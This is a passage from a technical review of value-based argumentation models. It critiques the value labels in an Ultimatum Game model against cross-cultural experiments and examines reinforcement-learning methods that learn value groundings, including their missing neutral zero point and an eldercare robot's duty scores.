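| Over 50% | Reject | G | M1 | C1 –, perhaps E + |
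| 50% | Accept | M1, M2, G, C2 | None | E + |
| 50% | Reject | G | M1 | C1 –, perhaps E + |
| 40–50% ("fair") | Accept | M1, M2 | E | None |
| 40–50% ("fair") | Reject | None | M1 | Perhaps E + |
| Under 40% | Accept | M1, M2, C1 | E, C2 | None |
| Under 40% | Reject | None | M1, C1 | Perhaps E + |

The clearest omission is the plus for equality when the respondent accepts half. Without it, nobody can use PRAS to argue that the proposer should offer half for the sake of equality, which is the most obvious reason to do so. The labels support only objections to unequal offers. The plus is still missing from the 2018 journal version.

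The two minuses missing for the proposer's contentment are a different kind of error, because the 2016 paper is inconsistent about them. Its main table omits both, but a later table, which attaches probabilities to the labels, includes them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon added them to the main table in 2018.

It is harder to say whether a rejection promotes equality. Taken literally, the definition gives equality a plus after every rejection, because both players end up with nothing. But suppose we compare the players' money before and after the game, and assume that both start with nothing. They start equal and stay equal after a rejection or an even split, so only accepting an unequal offer changes equality. This comparison reproduces the whole equality column, including the missing plus after a rejection, so the error may be in the definition rather than the table.

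The same comparison does not work for the proposer's money. If he starts with nothing, he loses no money when his offer is rejected, but the table shows a minus. If he starts with the whole sum, he loses money when his offer is accepted, but the table shows a plus. The money labels seem to compare the result with what he hoped to get.

The ranges also cause difficulty because an offer of over 50% could be an offer of everything. If the respondent accepts an offer of everything, the proposer gets nothing, just as he would after a rejection, but his money is labelled with a plus in one case and a minus in the other.

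### Comparing the model with experiments

A purely selfish respondent would accept any offer above zero, and a selfish proposer who knew this would offer as little as possible. People rarely play this way. Atkinson and Bench-Capon cite a meta-analysis of 37 papers in which proposers offered 40% on average and respondents rejected 16% of offers.

They also cite a study of fifteen small-scale societies that found large differences in what people offered and rejected. The Lamelara of Indonesia, who hunt whales in large crews, offered 58% on average and rejected no offers. The Machiguenga of Peru, who rarely cooperate outside the family, mostly made low offers and rejected only one. The Hadza of Tanzania rejected 24% of all offers, and the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected some offers of more than half.

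In 2018 Atkinson and Bench-Capon used descriptions of daily life to assign six weight profiles to seven of these societies, and calculated the best offer for each profile. They also lowered the boundary between low and fair offers from 40% to 35%. In the table, *p* is the probability that the respondent accepts.

| Society | Weights above zero | Best offer in the model | Most common offer observed |
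|---|---|---|---|
| Lamelara | M1 0.3, G 1 | Half | 50% |
| Orma | M1 0.3, C2 1 | Half | 50% |
| Machiguenga | M1 0.3 | Low | Under 25% |
| Ache | M1 1, M2 0.8, G 1, E 0.5 | Half | 50% |
| Hadza | M1 1, M2 0.8, E 0.5 | Half if *p* is under 0.4, otherwise low | 50% in a large camp, 20% in a small one |
| Gnau and Au | M1 0.5, C1 1 | Fair if *p* is under 0.4, otherwise low | 40% (Gnau), 30% (Au) |

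The match looks good. The Hadza result is the most impressive because one profile accounts for two different patterns. Respondents rejected 80% of low offers in the large camp and 31% in the small one, so *p* for a low offer was 0.2 and 0.69 respectively.

However, a proposer who cared only about his own money might have done the same. In the large camp, someone who offered 20% would have kept 80% of the sum a fifth of the time, or 16% on average. Offering half would have paid better as long as respondents accepted it at least a third of the time. In the small camp, offering 20% would have earned about 55% of the sum on average, more than offering half could earn. The Hadza results therefore do not show that the proposers cared about equality or the respondent's money.

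The model leaves out this explanation because it implies that a proposer who cares only about M1 should always make a low offer. That is true only if respondents are about as likely to accept a low offer as a high one. But if *p* is the same for every offer, the switch in the Hadza row is hard to explain. Of the values with weight in that profile, only M1 has a label after a rejection, so if a rejection affects M1 equally whatever the offer was, changing *p* cannot change which offer is best. The switch must come from amounts or probabilities that the article does not list.

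The Gnau result depends on a single label. When the probability of acceptance is below 0.4, the fair offer is best because it is the only offer whose rejection does not demote the proposer's contentment. If the modellers had counted 40% as a good offer, its rejection would also have demoted contentment, and the low offer would have been best at every probability. Even with the label as it is, the model recommends a low offer at *p* = 0.6, and the Gnau accepted 60% of offers overall. The prediction therefore holds only if Gnau proposers expected respondents to accept low offers much less often than offers in general.

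### Values chosen after the results

Atkinson and Bench-Capon already knew how each society had played when they chose its weights, which they describe as "reflecting our opinions" of its values. In another table, they list four sets of weights that make the low, fair, equal and very high offers, respectively, best at every probability, so some set of weights will fit whatever a society usually offers.

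Descriptions of daily life limit this freedom somewhat. Ache hunters leave their kill at the edge of camp for others to share, which is a reason, independent of the game, to give generosity a high weight. But the descriptions do not give numbers, and they can suggest more than one profile. The Hadza also share meat, but they get no weight for generosity because observers say they share reluctantly.

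A stronger test would measure people's values first and then predict their offers. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest using a questionnaire but leave this to future work.

Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, compared simulated agents with people, using 5,950 demands and replies from five studies of the Ultimatum Game. They simulated populations that followed values, norms or their own financial interest, and a mixed population in which some agents followed values and others followed norms. The mixed population's behaviour fell within the 95% confidence interval for human behaviour more often than that of the other populations, but it did not reproduce how respondents' behaviour changed over several rounds.

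The results from Mercuur and colleagues are some evidence that values help to explain how people play, but they do not support the six values in the Liverpool model. Mercuur and colleagues used only wealth and fairness, a choice they call "an educated guess", and assumed that anyone who cares more about one cares less about the other. They also compared averages and spreads, and different mixtures of values could produce the same ones.

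People can at least inspect explicit labels. The audit above was possible because Atkinson and Bench-Capon published both the definitions and the table. If they had published only a utility for each outcome, nobody could have noticed that equality was missing from the equal offer's labels. Critics of the road safety model can likewise trace each rule to a reply and see whose claim to dispute. This is a good reason to prefer explicit labels when people have to justify a decision to one another, but being open to inspection does not make the labels correct, and people can inspect only what the modeller wrote down.

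### Missing propositions and values

A careful reader can find the missing plus for equality because the omission conflicts with a definition. If the modellers had never thought of equality, there would have been no definition to conflict with, and the table would have looked complete, with five values and a sign for each.

The critical questions do not solve this problem. CQ9 and CQ10 cover other values that an action affects, but only those in V. In 2016 Atkinson and Bench-Capon let a critic ask whether any other values are relevant, which helps only if the critic already has one in mind. In 2018 they limited the question to values in the AATS+V. They also distinguish giving a value a weight of zero from not recognising it. A critic can challenge only the zero weight, because an absent value has no weight to challenge.

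The six values may omit one that matters to the Gnau and Au, which is freedom from obligation. According to the study, people there often refuse large gifts because accepting one creates an obligation that the giver may call in later. In the model, accepting more than half promotes the respondent's money and her contentment, and the only objection to it is that the split is unequal. The model can therefore include a reason for a Gnau respondent to refuse a large offer, but probably not her actual reason.

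A missing proposition causes a similar problem, because it merges states that should have different labels. The modellers considered a proposition for excessive accidents in version 1 of the road safety model but left it out, reasoning that accidents and deaths go together. As a result, the model cannot distinguish a policy that prevents crashes from one that only helps more people survive them, such as by providing faster ambulances. Both would lead to the same state and get the same label for the value of life. Counting injuries would require both the missing proposition and a new value.

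The privacy objection also needed both. Without a proposition for intrusion, installing cameras that motorists ignore leads back to the initial state, as does doing nothing, so the function δ would have to give the two moves the same label for freedom. The modellers could have used ε to label the action instead, but only after someone told them that privacy mattered.

In the example, that information came from civil liberties groups, not from any check on version 3. Consulting outsiders is probably the best way to find such gaps, but the results depend on who replies and what the analyst does with the replies. Atkinson and colleagues allow the analyst to reject some proposals immediately, such as hiring more traffic police when there is no money for them. A rejected action never enters the model, so later users of the model cannot find an argument for it.

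## Learning value labels from data

People can often judge which of two courses of action serves a value better, even if they cannot write down a rule for it. Two papers use such judgements, together with observed behaviour, to estimate the value labels that AATS+V modellers write by hand. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) studies one agent at a time. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to groups.

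In reinforcement learning, a program learns from numerical rewards which action to take in each state. Its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, and a sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain observed behaviour.

### Grounding and value system

Both papers separate what counts as serving a value from how much the value matters. The *grounding* measures how well a trajectory serves each value, so it corresponds to the labels. The *value system* is an agent's overall preference between trajectories, which depends on how the agent weighs the values, so it corresponds to the value ordering.

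For each value v, a reward function R_v : S × A → ℝ gives a number for taking an action in a state. Adding up these numbers gives the trajectory's alignment with the value, A_v(τ). An agent with the weights *w*_v then prefers trajectories with a higher weighted total:

A_v(τ) = Σ R_v(s, a)

total(τ) = Σ *w*_v · A_v(τ)

In an example from the paper on individual agents, a driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability.

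| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | –1.8 | –2.0 | –5.6 |
| Motorway | –2.1 | –1.2 | –5.4 |

The driver takes the motorway, although it is slower. An audience that simply ranked efficiency first would choose the city centre. Weights let a large gain on one value make up for a small loss on another, but their effect depends on the units. If the modeller measured fuel in units twice as large, the sustainability figures would be –1.0 and –0.6, and the same weights would favour the city centre.

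Both papers start from a given list of values, so the method cannot discover values outside that list. They also assume that the agents largely agree about the grounding, which rules out Mary and Jane's disagreement about what promotes happiness. A program that assumed a shared grounding would have to attribute the difference in their choices to different weights, and would probably infer that one of them cares more about money.

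### From comparisons to rewards, and from behaviour to weights

The program learns the grounding first, one value at a time. Its data are pairs of trajectories, τ and τ′, each with a number *y* between 0 and 1 for how much better τ serves the value. The number comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons:

*y* = exp A_v(τ) / (exp A_v(τ) + exp A_v(τ′))

Only the difference between the two alignments affects *y*. With the city centre as τ and the motorway as τ′, *y* is 0.57 for efficiency and 0.31 for sustainability.

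A neural network guesses the reward for each step. The program adds up the guesses along each trajectory and puts the totals into the same formula to get a prediction, *p*. It then adjusts the network to reduce this loss, averaged over the pairs:

L = –[*y* log *p* + (1 – *y*) log(1 – *p*)]

(The update rule printed in the algorithm leaves out the minus sign, so anyone who copies it literally will make the predictions worse.)

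People cannot easily give a number like 0.57, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking them to rate each trajectory and using the ratings in place of the alignments. The value of *y* then depends on the rating scale. Ratings of 4 and 3 out of five give 0.73, while 8 and 6 out of ten give 0.88, though many people would mean the same thing by both pairs.

The program uses comparisons for this stage because examples of good behaviour give too little information. If an expert always chooses *a* over *b* and *c*, we learn that *a* is best for the value but not whether *b* is better than *c*.

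For the agent's weights, however, the program relies on behaviour. It repeats four steps:

1. Guess the weights and combine the rewards for the separate values into one.
2. Work out the policy that this combined reward would produce.
3. Compare how often this policy and the real agent take each action in each state.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the difference.

### Simulated firefighters and drivers

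Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In Firefighters, an agent deals with a fire in a tall building. The agent's values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving lives above all else. In Roadworld, drivers choose routes through part of Shanghai's road network.

| | Firefighters | Roadworld |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Professionalism, proximity | Sustainability, comfort, efficiency |
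| States | 1,200 | 714 |
| Pairs of trajectories compared for each value | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Correct comparisons, learned grounding with true weights | 98.7–99.5% | 100% |
| Correct comparisons, learned grounding and learned weights | 99.2–99.6% | 95.0–99.8% |

The accuracy figures are averages over ten runs, and the ranges cover agents with different weights. The figures are high, but the test was easy in several ways. No people took part, and the simulation calculated every *y* from the true rewards, so the data contained no mistakes or disagreements. The researchers also learned the weights from each simulated agent's exact policy rather than a sample of its behaviour.

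Learning was especially easy in Roadworld. The true reward for each value is the negative of one of three costs (fuel, discomfort or time). The network received exactly these costs as inputs, so it only had to learn which cost matched which value.

The amount of data is also a problem if the aim is to save people work. Firefighters has 1,200 states and seven actions, which gives 8,400 state-action pairs. A person could have scored every pair for a value with fewer judgements than the 10,000 comparisons, each between two trajectories of 50 steps. The method could still save work in larger models, where a network can generalise from a small share of the cases, but the experiment does not test this.

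In Roadworld, the program reproduced the drivers' choices but did not always recover the weights behind them. One driver gave sustainability a weight of 0, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads also use less fuel in this model, so different weights can lead to the same routes. If we built arguments from the learned weights, we would wrongly attribute a concern for sustainability to this driver.

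### Several value systems in one group

The paper on groups keeps a single grounding but sorts agents into clusters, each with its own weights. The data are also simpler, since an agent only states which of two trajectories serves a value better, which it prefers overall, or that the two are equal.

The algorithm, SVSL-P, first learns from a fixed set of such answers. It then tries out policies based on what it has learned and asks agents to compare some of the resulting trajectories. After each round of questions, it moves every agent to the cluster that best fits that agent's answers and updates the rewards and weights.

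Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated 15 firefighters with five sets of weights. In a second model, where a car has to reach its destination, avoid endangering pedestrians and stay off bumpy roads, they simulated 28 agents with 14 sets of weights. They compared SVSL-P with SVSL, their earlier method, which makes no further queries, and with PbMORL, an existing algorithm that makes queries but does not form clusters. The table shows how often each method agreed with the agents on new comparisons.

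| | SVSL | PbMORL | SVSL-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters: overall preference | 91.5% | 92.2% | 96.8% |
| Firefighters: professionalism | 86.0% | 86.3% | 96.7% |
| Firefighters: proximity | 85.8% | 92.0% | 95.1% |
| Car: overall preference | 77.1% | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| Car: achievement | 77.5% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| Car: safety | 68.2% | 75.0% | 88.3% |
| Car: comfort | 62.8% | 64.9% | 74.8% |

SVSL-P did best on every row, but it was wrong about comfort in a quarter of the comparisons, even though the simulated agents all used the same definition of comfort. In the car model, it predicted overall preferences better than judgements about any single value. A program can therefore predict people's choices well while its value labels, which AATS+V needs, are less reliable.

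High agreement also did not guarantee sensible behaviour. Hypervolume measures how well a set of policies covers the best available compromises between the values. In Firefighters, policies trained on the true rewards scored 40.5, and those for SVSL-P's clusters scored 38.8. SVSL scored zero, although it predicted 91.5% of overall preferences. Its rewards suited the trajectories in its data but were unreliable for the new ones it tried, which is why SVSL-P keeps collecting preferences. In the car model, PbMORL's policies scored slightly higher than SVSL-P's.

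### What the reward can and cannot label

A learned reward depends on a state and an action. If the modeller replaces a single agent's actions with joint actions, the reward, like δ*, can distinguish Tom's fishing from Dick's, and fishing in fine weather from fishing in a gale. Neither δ nor ε can make both distinctions.

The papers, however, assign each action to one agent and treat everything else as part of the environment, so Ruth would get one number for catching the train, whatever Paul does. If saying goodbye is worth 1 for friendship and Paul keeps to his plan with probability 0.9, that number would average 0.9. At a probability of 0.1, it would average 0.1, which is still positive. An action that is certain to promote a value a little can therefore get the same number as one that might promote it a lot.

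A single number also combines the value of an activity with the value of its result, so Dick's reward for fishing would not show separately how much he dislikes the activity and how much he likes the fish.

### The missing zero

We could turn a learned reward into a label by writing a plus for a positive number, a minus for a negative one and an equals sign for zero. This works only if zero means neutral, and we cannot establish that from comparisons between trajectories of equal length.

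Suppose we add a constant *c* to the reward for every step. A trajectory with *n* steps then gains *nc*. If τ and τ′ both have *n* steps, the difference between them does not change:

[A_v(τ) + *nc*] – [A_v(τ′) + *nc*] = A_v(τ) – A_v(τ′)

Since *y* depends only on this difference, the original rewards and the shifted ones fit the data equally well. For example, suppose τ and τ′ have three steps each:

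| | Rewards along τ | Total | Rewards along τ′ | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4, 0, –0.2 | 0.2 | –0.1, 0.1, –0.3 | –0.3 | 0.5 |
| Add 0.5 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Subtract 0.5 | –0.1, –0.5, –0.7 | –1.3 | –0.6, –0.4, –0.8 | –1.8 | 0.5 |

The original rewards give two pluses, three minuses and an equals sign. The second row gives six pluses, so PRAS would produce an argument in favour of every step. The third gives six minuses, so PRAS would produce an argument against every step. We cannot tell which row is right by comparing τ and τ′.

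Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues want rewards that rank trajectories correctly, and they prove that adding a constant to every trajectory's total does not change the ranking, whatever the weights. The constant matters only when deciding whether a step promotes a value.

Neither paper collects judgements about whether a step is neutral. In the paper on groups, an agent can answer that two trajectories are equal, but the trajectories could be equally good or equally bad. Still, each experiment restricts the constant in some way.

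In the firefighters simulation from the paper on individual agents, every trajectory has 50 steps, so adding the same constant to every reward would not change the comparisons. The learned rewards still came out close to the true ones because the network can only produce numbers between –1 and 1. The true rewards for both values reach both ends of this range, so any noticeable shift would push some of them outside it. The position of zero therefore comes from the researchers' knowledge of the true range, which nobody would have for human judgements.

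Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also prove that well-chosen comparisons can recover the rewards exactly if each reward is a weighted sum of known features. The proof requires that no weighted sum of the features has the same non-zero total on every trajectory. Firefighters does not meet this condition because the network receives the fire's intensity as five binary inputs. Exactly one of them is 1 at each step, so their total over 50 steps is always 50.

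In Roadworld, zero clearly means no fuel, no discomfort or no time. But every road takes some time, so every move demotes efficiency. PRAS would give a driver objections to every road and no argument for taking any of them. To label a fast road as promoting efficiency, the modeller would have to choose a baseline, such as the average road.

Trajectories in the car model vary greatly in length, and each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before. A constant *c* added to the value of every step adds about 18*c* to a trajectory of 20 steps and 63*c* to one of 100. It can therefore change a comparison between them, so the data limit the constant. This gives the right zero only if the judges compare totals. A person who judges by overall impression may think that a long comfortable drive and a short one serve comfort equally well, and the program would then wrongly assign a comfortable minute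 a value of zero. The published measures cover comparisons and policies, so they do not show whether the program found the right zero.

A modeller could set the zero point by asking people directly whether some moves serve the value, harm it or do neither. In Firefighters, going up or down the stairs normally has a true reward of zero for both values. A modeller who knew this could subtract the learned reward for such a move from all the others.

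### An eldercare robot with a zero

An earlier design includes zero as a label. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes a robot that helps an elderly person at home. The robot has six actions, such as reminding the patient to take medicine, and seven duties, which serve as values. In each situation, every action gets a whole number for each duty. The number is positive if the action satisfies the duty, negative if it violates the duty, and zero if it does neither.

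Suppose it is time for the patient's medicine, the robot has given a reminder, the patient has refused, and the robot's battery is full. These are the scores for four of the actions on the four duties that distinguish them:

| Action | Stay ready | Minimise harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn that it will call an overseer | 0 | 1 | –1 | –1 |
| Notify the overseer | 0 | 1 | –1 | –2 |
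| Look for another task | –1 | –1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge the battery | 1 | –1 | –1 | 0 |

The robot warns the patient. It chooses using a *principle*, which is a set of clauses. Each clause specifies how much better one action must do than another on each duty, or how much worse it can do, to be preferable. One clause prefers an action that does at least 1 better at minimising harm, as long as it does not do too badly on certain other duties. Warning does 2 better than charging at minimising harm, so it meets this clause. The principle acts as a value ordering, but it can let different duties prevail in different situations.

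A program learned the principle from ethicists' judgements about pairs of actions. The scores come instead from a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on what the robot perceives, which a program built from examples the project's ethicist supplied. The scores include zero because the ethicist used it in those examples.

The robot's designers also had a way to find missing duties. When ethicists give contradictory judgements, the tool that learns the principle requires them to resolve the contradiction, and resolving these contradictions determines the list of duties and the range of scores. The 2026 papers have no comparable step.

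The principle uses only differences between scores, so adding 1 to every score would not change its ranking. But the zero point matters when Liao and colleagues turn the robot's choice into arguments, because an action normally gets an argument in its favour only if it satisfies at least one duty. In this situation, reminding the patient again satisfies none, so no argument supports it. If 1 were added to every score, all six actions would have an argument in their favour.

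### Asking a learned label for a reason

CQ4 is the question of whether an action really promotes the value it is supposed to promote. For example, a critic of the robot might ask why charging a full battery helps it to stay ready. The explanations that Liao and colleagues generate show which action's scores defeat another's, but they don't justify the scores. The score of 1 doesn't include a reason, though the decision tree could show which perceptions led to it and the ethicist could perhaps explain it.

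In the 2026 papers, the weights are much easier to inspect than the grounding. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a weighted sum for the value system partly because people can interpret it, and they warn that using a neural network instead would seriously harm interpretability. Yet the rewards for Firefighters come from a network with three hidden layers. CQ4 challenges the rewards, so it applies to the part that people cannot easily read.

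Someone defending a learned label could cite the comparisons it was learned from, for example that people judged trajectories with an early evacuation to be better for proximity. These comparisons are evidence that people see early evacuation as good for proximity, and they may be the best evidence available in a dispute about what a group means by a value. But they do not explain why people see it this way, whereas one of Jane's or Mary's rules would.

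The true rewards in Firefighters show what a rule adds. When there are people to evacuate, the professionalism of evacuating them is:

1 – 0.2 × fire intensity – 0.1 × knowledge

Knowledge is 1 if the firefighter knows the state of the building and 0 otherwise, so the rule makes an evacuation less professional when the firefighter is well informed. The article's description of the same action implies the opposite. A reader can quickly find this apparent mistake in the formula. The network learned to reproduce the formula's judgements with about 99% accuracy, presumably including the mistake, but nobody could find it by looking at the network's parameters.

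A modeller could describe the start state, the joint action and the end state to a language model, and ask whether the transition promotes, demotes or does not affect each value, and why. The answers would also supply the zero that comparisons leave out. None of the three papers tests this. The reasons would need checking separately from the labels, because a model can produce a plausible reason for a wrong label, or one unrelated to how it produced the label.

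In a useful test, several people and the model being tested would label the same transitions, and agreement would be reported separately for promoted (+), demoted (−) and neutral (=) labels. Half of the 24 labels printed for the road safety model are neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would reach 50% agreement without identifying any reason to act.
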